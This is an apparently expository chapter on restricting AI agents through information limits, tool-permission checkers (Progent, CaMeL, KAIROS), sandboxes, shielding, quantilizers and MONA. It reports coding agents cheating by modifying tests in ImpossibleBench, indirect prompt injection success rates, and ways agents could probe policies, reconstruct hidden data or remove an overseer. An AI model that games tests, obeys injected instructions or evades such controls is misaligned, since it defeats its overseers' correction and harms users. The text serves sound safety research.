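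Suppose an agent faces a lock with 1,024 equally likely settings. That is ten bits of uncertainty, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. With no other information, the agent's first guess opens the lock with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Now it receives three bits of information before guessing. Three bits can carry $2^3 = 8$ different messages, and the agent can have only one first guess for each message. However clever it is, then, it can open the lock on the first try for at most eight of the 1,024 settings:

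$$P(\text{first guess opens the lock}) \le \frac{8}{1{,}024} = \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.8\%$$

The agent reaches this limit if each message narrows the possibilities to 128 settings.

Mestel (2019) proves a more general version in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*. When a system's inputs fully determine its outputs, seeing those outputs can multiply an observer's chance of guessing correctly by at most the number of different outputs the observer might see.

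This works only if "three bits" means at most eight possible messages. A limit on the average amount of information is not enough. Mestel retells an example from Smith in which a system leaks the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise leaks nothing. Applied to the lock, such a system leaks only 1.25 bits on average, but the agent's first guess succeeds more than 12.5% of the time.

The limit also applies to each attempt separately, so repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. *Low-Complexity Dynamic Directional Modulation* (2023), a paper about eavesdropping on radio signals, notes that a bound of this type grows by a factor of $g$ for $g$ guesses. With three bits of information, the limit after $g$ attempts is $8g/1{,}024$, which reaches 1 at 128 attempts. Even an agent that knows nothing will get in after at most 1,024 attempts, which take about 17 minutes at one per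 second.

An agent can also learn from its attempts. If the lock stays shut, the agent has ruled out one setting. If the lock also shows whether the guess was too high or too low, the agent can open it in at most eleven attempts without any help beforehand, and the operator's care over those three bits was wasted. So limiting an agent's knowledge may do very little to control it unless the operator also limits how often it can try and what it learns from each attempt.

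### Hiding the tests from a coding agent

Coding agents routinely write a program, run the tests, see what failed, change the program and try again. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used this setting in *ImpossibleBench* to measure cheating, and one of their experiments directly tests blinding.

Zhong and colleagues took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so any agent that passed must have cheated. They told the agents to follow the written instructions and not to modify the tests, but gave them full access to the test files. On 349 tasks from realistic software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with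 conflicting tests.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero. It also made the agents worse at the unaltered tasks, presumably because reading the tests helps with honest programming too. With read-only access to the tests, the agents did as well as before on the unaltered tasks and could no longer change the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways. Read-only access helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by changing the tests.

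Zhong and colleagues also measured the effect of allowing several submissions with feedback. On average across the models, this raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. The feedback helped the agents both do the task and cheat, roughly as one would expect from Blackwell's theorem.

A stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on a simpler set of programming problems, but a similar change only reduced it from 66% to 54% on the realistic projects. Hiding the tests was much more dependable than instructions on those projects, although it only removed the opportunity to cheat. The models tested were the leading ones of 2025, and newer ones might respond differently to both methods.

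### Reconstructing a missing feature

Blinding an agent to a variable works well if the agent can't infer that variable from the other things it observes. Often it can, and this is the main way that observation limits fail.

Suppose an operator hides an attribute with two equally common values, leaving only weak clues that each point to the right value 60% of the time. One such clue is nearly useless. But if the clues are independent, following the majority of ten gives the right value about 73% of the time, and a hundred about 98%. Real clues overlap, so they add up more slowly, but a large system may have thousands of them. An operator who checks the remaining columns one at a time may find nothing suspicious.

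Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, studied a case of this on Facebook. The company's Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled the people on a list supplied by an advertiser. In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit over housing discrimination and agreed to change the tool for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or the "interested in" field of a user's profile.

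Sapiezynski and colleagues used public voter records to build lists of 10,000 people with a known make-up, for example only women. They gave each list to both tools, ran the same plain search engine advertisement to the two resulting audiences, and compared who saw it. When the list contained only women, the old tool's audience was 96.1% women and the new tool's was 91.2%. When it contained only men, the old tool's audience was over 99% men and the new tool's was over 95%. For lists of people aged 18 to 24, the audience's average age was 21.9 with either tool.

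Removing the features therefore had only a small effect. Some of the skew came from how Facebook delivers advertisements. With the old tool, for instance, a list that was half men produced an audience that was about 70% men. But the researchers expected this to affect both tools equally, and it can't explain why a list of women still led to an audience of women. They didn't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or of building the tool badly. The new tool was searching for people who resembled those on the list, not for a way around a restriction, and people of the same gender and age evidently behave similarly online.

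An agent could also deliberately infer what it isn't allowed to see. The office assistant can't open the salary folder, but it may be able to see pension contributions, department budgets and a mortgage lender's request to confirm someone's income. If its task gives it a reason to know a salary, it can probably estimate one. The company could hide those documents too, but the assistant needs some of them for its work, so the more the company hides, the less useful the assistant becomes.

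One way to look for such leaks is to train a separate model to predict the hidden variable from everything the agent can still see. If the model succeeds, the limit has failed. A failed prediction is only mildly reassuring, because a more capable agent might succeed with the same clues.

### Throttling what an agent can think about

An agent can also learn by thinking, without any new observations. With a few facts about its programmer and a lot of computing power, it might work out how she would react to a particular message. Alignment researchers use the term "logical information" for what one learns from the result of a computation. A proposal called throttling logical information would limit it, so that an agent could think hard about a cure for cancer but not about how to persuade its operators to accept a fake one.

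In the proposal's toy model, a person in a closed room reads the agent's plans and approves or rejects them. Let $H$ stand for the person's responses. The agent has a knowledge base $K$, which holds the results of the computations it has run so far. Before it can run a new computation $X$, it has to ask an overseer, a program that is better at prediction than the agent is. The overseer estimates how much the result $x$ would improve its own predictions of the person, and approves the computation only if the improvement is small. With uncertainty measured as entropy, the rule might be

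$$\text{Ent}\big[P(H \mid K)\big] - \text{Ent}\big[P(H \mid K \cup \{X = x\})\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the overseer's probability estimate and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance.

The argument for safety relies on the overseer being a better predictor than the agent when both use the same knowledge base. The overseer has kept that knowledge base so limited that even it could not predict the person well enough to manipulate them, so the agent can't either.

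The proposal's author published this argument along with a long list of reasons why it fails. Many of them are leaks:

- The agent may ask to run a computation that is itself a very intelligent system. That system could search for a result that the overseer wrongly considers harmless, or it could manipulate the agent or the overseer.
- A refusal is informative, because it tells the agent that the computation has something to do with the person.
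- The rule ignores ordinary observations. With enough data about how people behave, a simple learning program could find manipulative messages without any computation that amounts to a detailed model of a person. The agent could also see the result of a computation on some other machine.
- The agent may know enough about the person before the throttling starts.

If the overseer can already predict the person, no computation will improve its predictions, and it will approve everything. As the knowledge base grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time to think it may discover that results it approved long ago are revealing after all. If it tries to judge a computation by all the results it might have, it must reason sensibly about results that are logically impossible, which is an unsolved problem. The argument depends on the overseer predicting as well as any comparable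 program in all these situations. Even if it did, checking every computation against every message the person might receive would take a great deal of computation.

Total uncertainty may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the person answers yes or no and explains each no at length. The agent could become almost certain of getting a yes while becoming less certain about what explanation would follow a no. The total would hardly change, so the overseer would see no reason to object.

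Keeping an agent from learning about people also limits the work it can do. A faster way of inverting matrices would help with both cancer research and predicting people, so the overseer might have to forbid it. Studying anything that people have made or thought about reveals something about people. The more fundamental problem is that the agent is searching for a plan the person would approve, so whatever it finds is information about the person. An agent that can't reason about humans can't work out what would be useful to them. The overseer could hide only the person's reactions to certain messages, but then the agent could look for manipulative messages among the rest.

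An agent kept ignorant of people can still harm them. Throttling gives the agent a strong reason to get rid of the overseer, and the rule about modelling the person doesn't protect the overseer. An agent can also destroy something it doesn't understand, or set off a weapon without being able to predict how anyone will respond.

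## Restricting tools, features and actions

An agent that knows very little can still do damage if its tools allow it, so operators also restrict actions directly. A company could switch off a whole feature of the office assistant, such as web browsing, or take away a single tool, such as the one that deletes files. It could also keep a tool but allow only certain uses of it, as Zhong and colleagues did when they let coding agents read the test files but not change them.

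### One request, step by step

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the software that carries out the model's requests the "harness", and notes that it can hold an action until somebody approves it. An operator can therefore put a checking program between the model and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is one such program, and its rules are simple enough to try on the office assistant.

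Suppose the employee asks the assistant to tell a supplier that an invoice has the wrong order number. The company's policy lets the assistant search the accounts folder and email any address in the supplier register, but forbids it from attaching the confidential price list.

The model writes a call to the mail tool, with a recipient, a message and perhaps an attachment. The checker picks out the rules about that tool and first tries those that forbid calls. If the attachment is the price list, it blocks the call. Otherwise it looks for a rule that permits the call, and if the recipient is in the register, the call runs unchanged. If no rule fits, the checker blocks the call.

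After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, let the user decide, or send the model an error message. It normally sends the message, which contains the reason for the block and an instruction to try other tools or arguments and continue the task. An agent that mistyped an address can then correct it. The message would also help an agent looking for a way around the policy, because each refusal reveals a little more about what the policy allows.

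### Instructions and enforced rules

If the company wrote the same rules into the assistant's prompt instead, it would be relying on the assistant to obey them. The checker compares the recipient with a list, and its result doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think software has an advantage over human agents here, because the law mostly disciplines people after they act, whereas a software interface can leave an action out.

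The difference matters most when someone else is also giving the model instructions. A language model receives its operator's prompt and the mail it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts have authority. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material the agent will read, such as a web page or a message, hoping the agent will carry them out.

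In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which the material the agent reads contains an attacker's goal. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and no defence, 47.0% of the attacks succeeded. Marking the outside text as data made no real difference (49.2%), and neither did repeating the user's task after it (44.6%). Repeating the task helped more with a different model, Qwen3.6-35B, where it cut successful attacks from 28.3% to 14.4%.

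### The lethal trifecta

Some combinations of tools are dangerous even if each tool is harmless alone. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a rule about the worst of them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
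- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

If an agent can read private data, receive messages from strangers and send messages itself, an attacker can write to it, ask for the data and receive it. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft. The office assistant has all three as soon as someone connects it to a mailbox. The company could let the assistant draft replies but have the employee send them, which removes the obvious way for the data to get out.

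Blocking every route by which data can leak is harder. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image from a website or by offering the user a link to click. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route the data took. But people increasingly combine tools from different suppliers, and no vendor can check those combinations. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security. The problem has persisted. His weblog's *lethal-trifecta* tag includes a post on ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026.

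The rule is easy to apply because it only requires knowing what an agent is connected to, but it only covers data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still follow an instruction in a message to delete the accounts folder. Dividing the three capabilities among several agents is an obvious next step, but it has its own problems.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent's task changes from one request to the next, so the permissions it needs change too. An assistant needs a tool for sending mail if an employee asks it to update a colleague, but if she only wants a summary of her unread messages, an attacker could use the same tool to steal them.

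Operators can write such restrictions as a forbidden list or a permitted list. Security engineers tend to prefer permitted lists because they block cases nobody thought of, which a forbidden list would let through. Progent refuses by default, so its policy works like a permitted list. The level of detail also matters. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that removes whole tools before the agent starts. The filter made the agent less useful and stopped fewer attacks, because it could only remove the mail tool altogether or allow mail to anyone.

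Nobody wants to write a new permitted list for every request, so in Progent a language model writes the first policy from the user's request. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more. This is risky, because what the agent learns may include an attacker's text. Progent therefore checks whether each change would add permissions. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

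$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

that is, if it allows nothing that the old policy didn't. Any other change needs approval. The rules are precise enough for a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to make this comparison without a language model. Between approvals, then, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. The first policy only allows the agent to look for that email, which contains a request for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading the messages and posting the summary require new permissions, which someone has to approve. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows automatically to messages addressed to that name. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction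 caused the model that writes the policy to propose letting the agent send mail, that would be a new permission, and the approver could refuse it.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo added permissions, so a human approving those additions would have had few to review.

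In these tests, however, the researchers approved every addition automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about shrinking permissions therefore had little effect, and the low attack rates mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies. The first policy alone cut the AgentDojo attack rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attack succeeded.

Progent also helped with models that already resisted most injections. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

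A policy protects only against what its writers anticipated. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that Progent's firm guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. The office assistant's policy, for example, forbids attaching the price list to a message, but the assistant could still copy the prices into the text. Progent also can't check tools built into the agent when it runs as a separate program, a setup that requires no changes to the agent.

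### Separating the plan from the data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which restricts how outside text can influence an agent's actions. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) said it seemed to be an important advance and relayed a description of it as treating language models as untrusted parts of a secure system.

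*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a system that uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside content, and it writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan.

Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to find the invoice number in a supplier's message and send it to the accounts department. The privileged model writes a plan that fetches the message, uses the quarantined model to extract the number and emails the result to accounts. If the message also contains an instruction to forward the inbox, that instruction can at most make the quarantined model return a wrong invoice number, because the plan has no step for forwarding the inbox and the quarantined model can't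 add one.

A wrong value can still do harm, for example if it is the account number for a payment. The interpreter therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their tags. A policy could block any payment to an account number that came from an email.

These policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or passed on before the agent finishes, a requirement that a check on a single call can't naturally express. Checking each call only when the agent tries to make it can also waste work. If cutting a computer off from the network requires approval and the plan doesn't include a request for it, CaMeL detects the omission only when the agent reaches that step.

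CaMeLoT, their extension, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of all the paths the program might take and checks rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. If some path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The diagram simplifies loops by letting them repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

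### Isolated environments

If an agent can write and run programs, a checker on its tool calls may allow a request to run a script without detecting what the script then does to files and websites. A sandbox limits what the script can reach by running the agent and everything it starts inside a separate virtual computer with few connections to anything else.

Hempel and colleagues built KAIROS around such an environment. Every action the agent takes on the user's files or the network must pass a monitor outside the virtual computer, whether it began as a tool call or a line in a script. They distinguish confinement, which ensures that nothing leaves without passing the monitor, from authorisation, which determines what the monitor lets through. Isolation provides only confinement, so an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can still do plenty of harm with the access its operator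 gave it.

Authorising an agent's actions is difficult because the first step of an attack often looks like ordinary work. For example, a malicious online guide might tell a coding agent to add a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the project, but many legitimate ones include the same step. A monitor that has to decide immediately must either block normal work or let some attacks through.

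KAIROS can postpone the decision by applying the change to a copy of the files, which the agent then works with. If the new script tries to send a private key to a stranger, the policy blocks the attempt and a reviewer, either a person or another language model, discards the script. The monitor can also hold some outgoing requests and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the reviewer has to decide before the request goes out. The reviewer handles only cases that the policy leaves open and can't overturn a refusal.

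In the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the policy allowed 83% of the agent's actions without review. When Hempel and colleagues removed the reviewer and blocked every action the policy couldn't decide on, attacks succeeded about as often as before, so the policy provided most of the protection. But the agent completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks, down from 85.1% with the reviewer.

Confinement works however the agent behaves, provided that the virtual computer has no flaw that lets the agent escape and the monitor covers every connection. Authorisation depends more on the agent's behaviour. KAIROS recognises untrusted data by matching it with text the agent has read earlier, so Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent may obey an attacker but won't deliberately disguise the data. That assumption is reasonable for prompt injection, but less so for an agent with harmful goals of its own,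 which might well disguise what it sends.

### Harm prevented and tasks completed

Hempel and colleagues compared the three designs on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, and on AgentDyn, with GPT-4o as the agent. AgentDyn is a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. All the AgentDyn figures except those for KAIROS come from the benchmark's developers. In the table, "Tasks" means ordinary tasks completed with no attack under way.

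| Defence | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | not tested | not tested |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

On AgentDojo, roughly 296 of the 629 attacks succeeded with no defence, compared with 72 against Progent, 17 against KAIROS and one against CaMeL. However, CaMeL also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by more than half. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another defence, reports a similar result. In its tests, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under Progent.

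Progent did much worse here than in its designers' own tests, where only 1.0% of attacks succeeded. The two sets of tests used different models as agents, which may explain part of the gap. Shi and colleagues also left out two of the attacks, which try to make the agent recommend one legitimate hotel over another, because Progent isn't meant to stop them. The comparison comes from KAIROS's designers, who wrote the policies for their own system and ran each configuration once. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so the comparison covers KAIROS's decisions but not the virtual computer that is supposed to confine the agent.

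Progent's low attack rate on AgentDyn is weak evidence that it makes agents safer, because the agent completed only 6.7% of its tasks, and an agent that does so little will also do little of what attackers want. *AgentDyn* (2026) makes this point about most of the defences it tested with GPT-4o. It is hard to list what an agent may do before knowing what the task will involve, and refusing everything else by default then blocks legitimate work. CaMeL has a related problem because it writes its plan before the agent has read anything, so Hempel and colleagues left it out of these tests. KAIROS kept the agent useful when there was no attack. Under attack, however, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, partly because later steps depended on actions that the monitor was still holding.

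CaMeL may reduce usefulness less when the models are more capable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it for systems of several agents, using five language models. This version made the systems less useful, but the loss tended to shrink as the models became more capable and was modest for the strongest. The researchers set no policies about data, so the results leave out any loss of usefulness from such policies.

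### Shielding

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and rewarding good results. An untrained agent tries many actions, including dangerous ones. A shield is a checker that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, whereas Progent lets the model propose any tool call and then allows or blocks it.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the method in a simple grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Software first builds a formal model of the environment, with every state $s$, every action $a$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the action leads to state $s'$. It then computes a risk for each action in each state. One way to define this risk is as the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible:

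$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $v(s')$ is 1 if $s'$ is unsafe, and otherwise it is the lowest risk among the actions available in $s'$. The shield allows the agent to take only actions with $r(s,a) \le \delta$, where the operator chooses the threshold $\delta$.

With $\delta = 0$, the guarantee is absolute if the agent starts in a state that has at least one zero-risk action. By the formula, such an action can lead only to safe states that also have a zero-risk action. The agent therefore always has a permitted action and never reaches an unsafe state, whatever it has learned or is rewarded for. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes the shield as a wrapper around the environment that makes unsafe states unreachable.

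A threshold above zero is more practical in an uncertain world, but the small risks add up. Suppose $\delta$ is 1% and the agent keeps crossing an icy tile where it has a 0.5% chance of sliding into the lava. After 50 crossings, the chance that it has fallen in is

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* tracks a safety budget so that the shield can account for how much risk remains acceptable.

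The shield's proof is about its model of the environment, so the proof can be correct and still not keep the agent safe if the model is wrong. If the true chance of sliding is 5%, an accurate shield would remove the action, but a shield that uses the 0.5% figure allows it. Over 50 crossings, the agent then has about a 92% chance of falling in.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the real probabilities are usually unknown. Its method estimates a range for each probability that matters for safety and makes the shield safe for every value in the range. The guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the probabilities as the agent acts, but it needs a complete list of the states and the possible moves between them. *RECREG* (2026) estimates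 the danger without a ready-made model, but the guarantee for its deep-learning version depends on the learned model being well calibrated.

No one has such a model for an office assistant. It would have to cover everything that might follow from an email, including the probability that a supplier forwards it to a competitor. Checkers for language-model agents therefore judge a call by its form and by where its data came from, which they can establish, and mostly ignore its consequences. CaMeLoT applies the mathematics of shielding to the agent's plan, which is a short program, rather than to the world in which the plan runs.

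### Harmful uses of permitted actions

Even under a correct policy with no gaps, a mail tool can send improper replies as well as proper ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can send private data out in a plausible message. The paper recommends adding CaMeL's checks on each call, since they take account of where the data came from. But the office assistant has to include some company information in its replies, and checking the source of that information doesn't establish whether a particular sentence should have gone to the supplier.

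Tasks that tell the assistant to follow a document's instructions are especially difficult. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever a certain email says, she has in a sense approved any instruction in it, even one written by an attacker. Hempel and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested KAIROS against an attacking model that could rewrite its injections over six rounds. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against KAIROS, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent, and the attacks that still worked against KAIROS targeted tasks of this kind.

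An agent can also cause harm through what it tells its user. An AI travel agent can praise the wrong hotel without making a forbidden tool call. Shi et al. and Hempel et al. both exclude harmful text from the scope of their designs, so the user has to judge the advice herself.

In all these benchmarks, the harmful goal comes from an outsider, and the attack usually needs a conspicuous action to succeed, such as a payment to a stranger. An agent with a harmful plan of its own could spread it over many calls that its policy permits. Researchers don't yet know how well these designs would cope with that. According to Hempel and colleagues, no existing benchmark contains an attack in which every step is legitimate on its own.

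## Limiting computation, memory and planning

An agent that spreads a harmful plan over many permitted steps has to work out the plan, keep track of it and have time to finish it. An operator can make this harder by limiting the agent's computing power, memory or running time. A developer can also limit how hard the agent searches for the best action or how far ahead it learns to plan.

### Artificial stupidity

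In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match a human's ability. They give the example of video games, where developers make computer-controlled enemies miss the first shot even though the enemies could have perfect aim. They proposed limiting an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this way, meaning a hypothetical system that could handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can.

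They set the ceiling at human level because they fear that people would lose control of anything much more intelligent. They don't expect AI to stop at that level by itself, since Go programs went from strong amateur to superhuman within months. They think the ceiling also protects the other limits, because an AGI no more persuasive than a person would be unable to talk people into removing them.

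Trazzi and Yampolskiy would cap four resources:

- **Storage.** They estimate that the brain holds at most $10^{15}$ bits, but they would allow an AGI far less. They consider more than about 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the system could then carry a copy of Wikipedia with it.
- **Working memory.** People can hold about seven items in mind at once. The AGI would have room for two or three references to items in its long-term memory, and it would retrieve them slowly.
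- **Processing speed.** The AGI would wait before responding to a complex image, which takes a person up to a tenth of a second to process. It would also take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes, as people do.
- **Operations per second.** The limit would be no higher than the brain's rate, which Bostrom once put at $10^{17}$ at most.

They would also forbid the system to rewrite its own code, and build in some human biases. One is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things take, which might spoil an attempt to seize power but would also spoil useful plans. Another is conservatism, which is supposed to make the AGI keep its initial values, and this helps only if those values were good.

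The storage cap shows how hard it is to turn this idea into numbers. The models in the Deep Ignorance experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. That put them over the limit, although even the unfiltered one scored only 45% on general exam questions. A cap can also be too loose. Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that the brain may not have evolved to be efficient, so an AGI could think better with the same number of operations. They conclude that designers would have to specify the system's algorithms and structure as well as its hardware.

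They acknowledge other weaknesses. Their design assumes that the first AGI will be a neural network that imitates the brain. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may conflict with letting people correct the system. Such heavy constraints may also make general intelligence impossible. Even if the method worked, it would offer no way to build a safe superintelligence.

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, contrast artificial stupidity with "eternal creativity", an approach that would enhance the abilities of people and machines instead of restricting the machines. Its supporters care less about how intelligent a system is than about whether it can consciously create and understand explanations. They regard superintelligence as mostly a matter of speed and memory, which people could match with better technology. If they are right, capping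 an AI at human level limits the wrong property, but the paper leaves the question open.

### Steps and notes

A limit on running time is much easier to apply, because the operator only has to count steps. In the earlier example of the lock with 1,024 settings, suppose the operator allows an agent twenty steps per request and each guess takes one step. An agent with no other information then has a 20/1,024 chance, or about 2%, of opening the lock during a single request.

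Over many requests, the result depends on the agent's memory. If the agent keeps notes of the settings it has tried, it will open the lock by the 52nd request at the latest. If the operator wipes the notes after every request and the agent starts again with random guesses, its chance of having opened the lock by then is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{1{,}024}\right)^{52} \approx 64\%$$

Erasing an agent's notes between requests slows it down, but less than one might hope. The measure fails completely if the agent can leave a list somewhere else, such as in a drafts folder. It also hinders legitimate work that takes more than one request.

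### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how hard the agent searches for the best action, without restricting its hardware. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action may choose one that scores well only because the designers left something out of the score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, mentions a system that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer.

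A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$ (the top tenth if $q = 0.1$), and picks one at random according to the original weights. With $q = 1$ it behaves like the person, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions the person might take.

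Let $b(a)$ be the probability that the person takes action $a$, and let $T$ be the top group, whose probabilities add up to $q$. The quantilizer takes an action in $T$ with probability $b(a)/q$ and never takes any other action. If $h(a)$ is the harm that an action causes, and harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is

$$\sum_{a \in T} \frac{b(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_{a} b(a)\,h(a)$$

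The right-hand side sums over all ordinary actions, so it is at least as large as the left. It equals the person's expected harm divided by $q$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and one with $q = 0.01$ at most a hundred times.

Suppose the office assistant has to get a refund from a supplier. One employee in a thousand would forge a document to do it, and a forgery costs the company $20,000 on average, so ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of $20 per refund. If forgery gets the highest score, a maximiser forges every time, at an expected cost of $20,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ forges 1% of the time, at an expected cost of $200, even if the designers haven't noticed that the score rewards forgery.

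No other rule with this guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a rule chose some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the person does, and all the harm came from that action, the rule would break the bound. A rule that is safe whichever actions are harmful must therefore choose no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the person does. Within that limit, a rule maximizes its expected score by choosing the top-scoring actions as often as it can, as a quantilizer does.

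MIRI also discusses an older worry that an agent willing to settle for a good enough result might get it by building a maximiser. People hardly ever do this in their work, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either.

The guarantee depends on the distribution of ordinary actions. If employees often make a harmful mistake, ten times the resulting harm could be large. If every high-scoring action is harmful, a quantilizer will choose harmful actions too, though no more often than the bound allows.

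Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The derivation suggests that this is partly because the increase in risk compounds with each choice. Suppose a disaster requires five particular choices in a row, and an employee makes each of them 1% of the time, causing the disaster with probability $10^{-10}$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that chooses each step separately could make each choice 10% of the time and cause the disaster with probability $10^{-5}$, 100,000 times as often. If it ranked whole plans instead, the disaster would again be at most ten times as likely as with the employee. But the agent would be less inventive, because it could only choose among plans that an employee might have produced from start to finish.

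It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter who proposes a related design, risk-averse AI, calls training one an open problem. A developer with a trustworthy model of ordinary behaviour could sample ten actions from it and take the one with the highest score. This method would choose any given action at most ten times as often as the person would, so the same bound on harm holds. The difficult part is getting a model that stays accurate when the agent is in a situation no employee has faced.

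### MONA

A developer can also limit how far ahead an agent learns to plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. The agent can therefore learn a long plan that earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps.

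The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training reinforces each action only for the reward it gets at that step:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The second term, $r^A$, is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. If an action would help later for a reason the overseer doesn't understand, training does not encourage the agent to take it.

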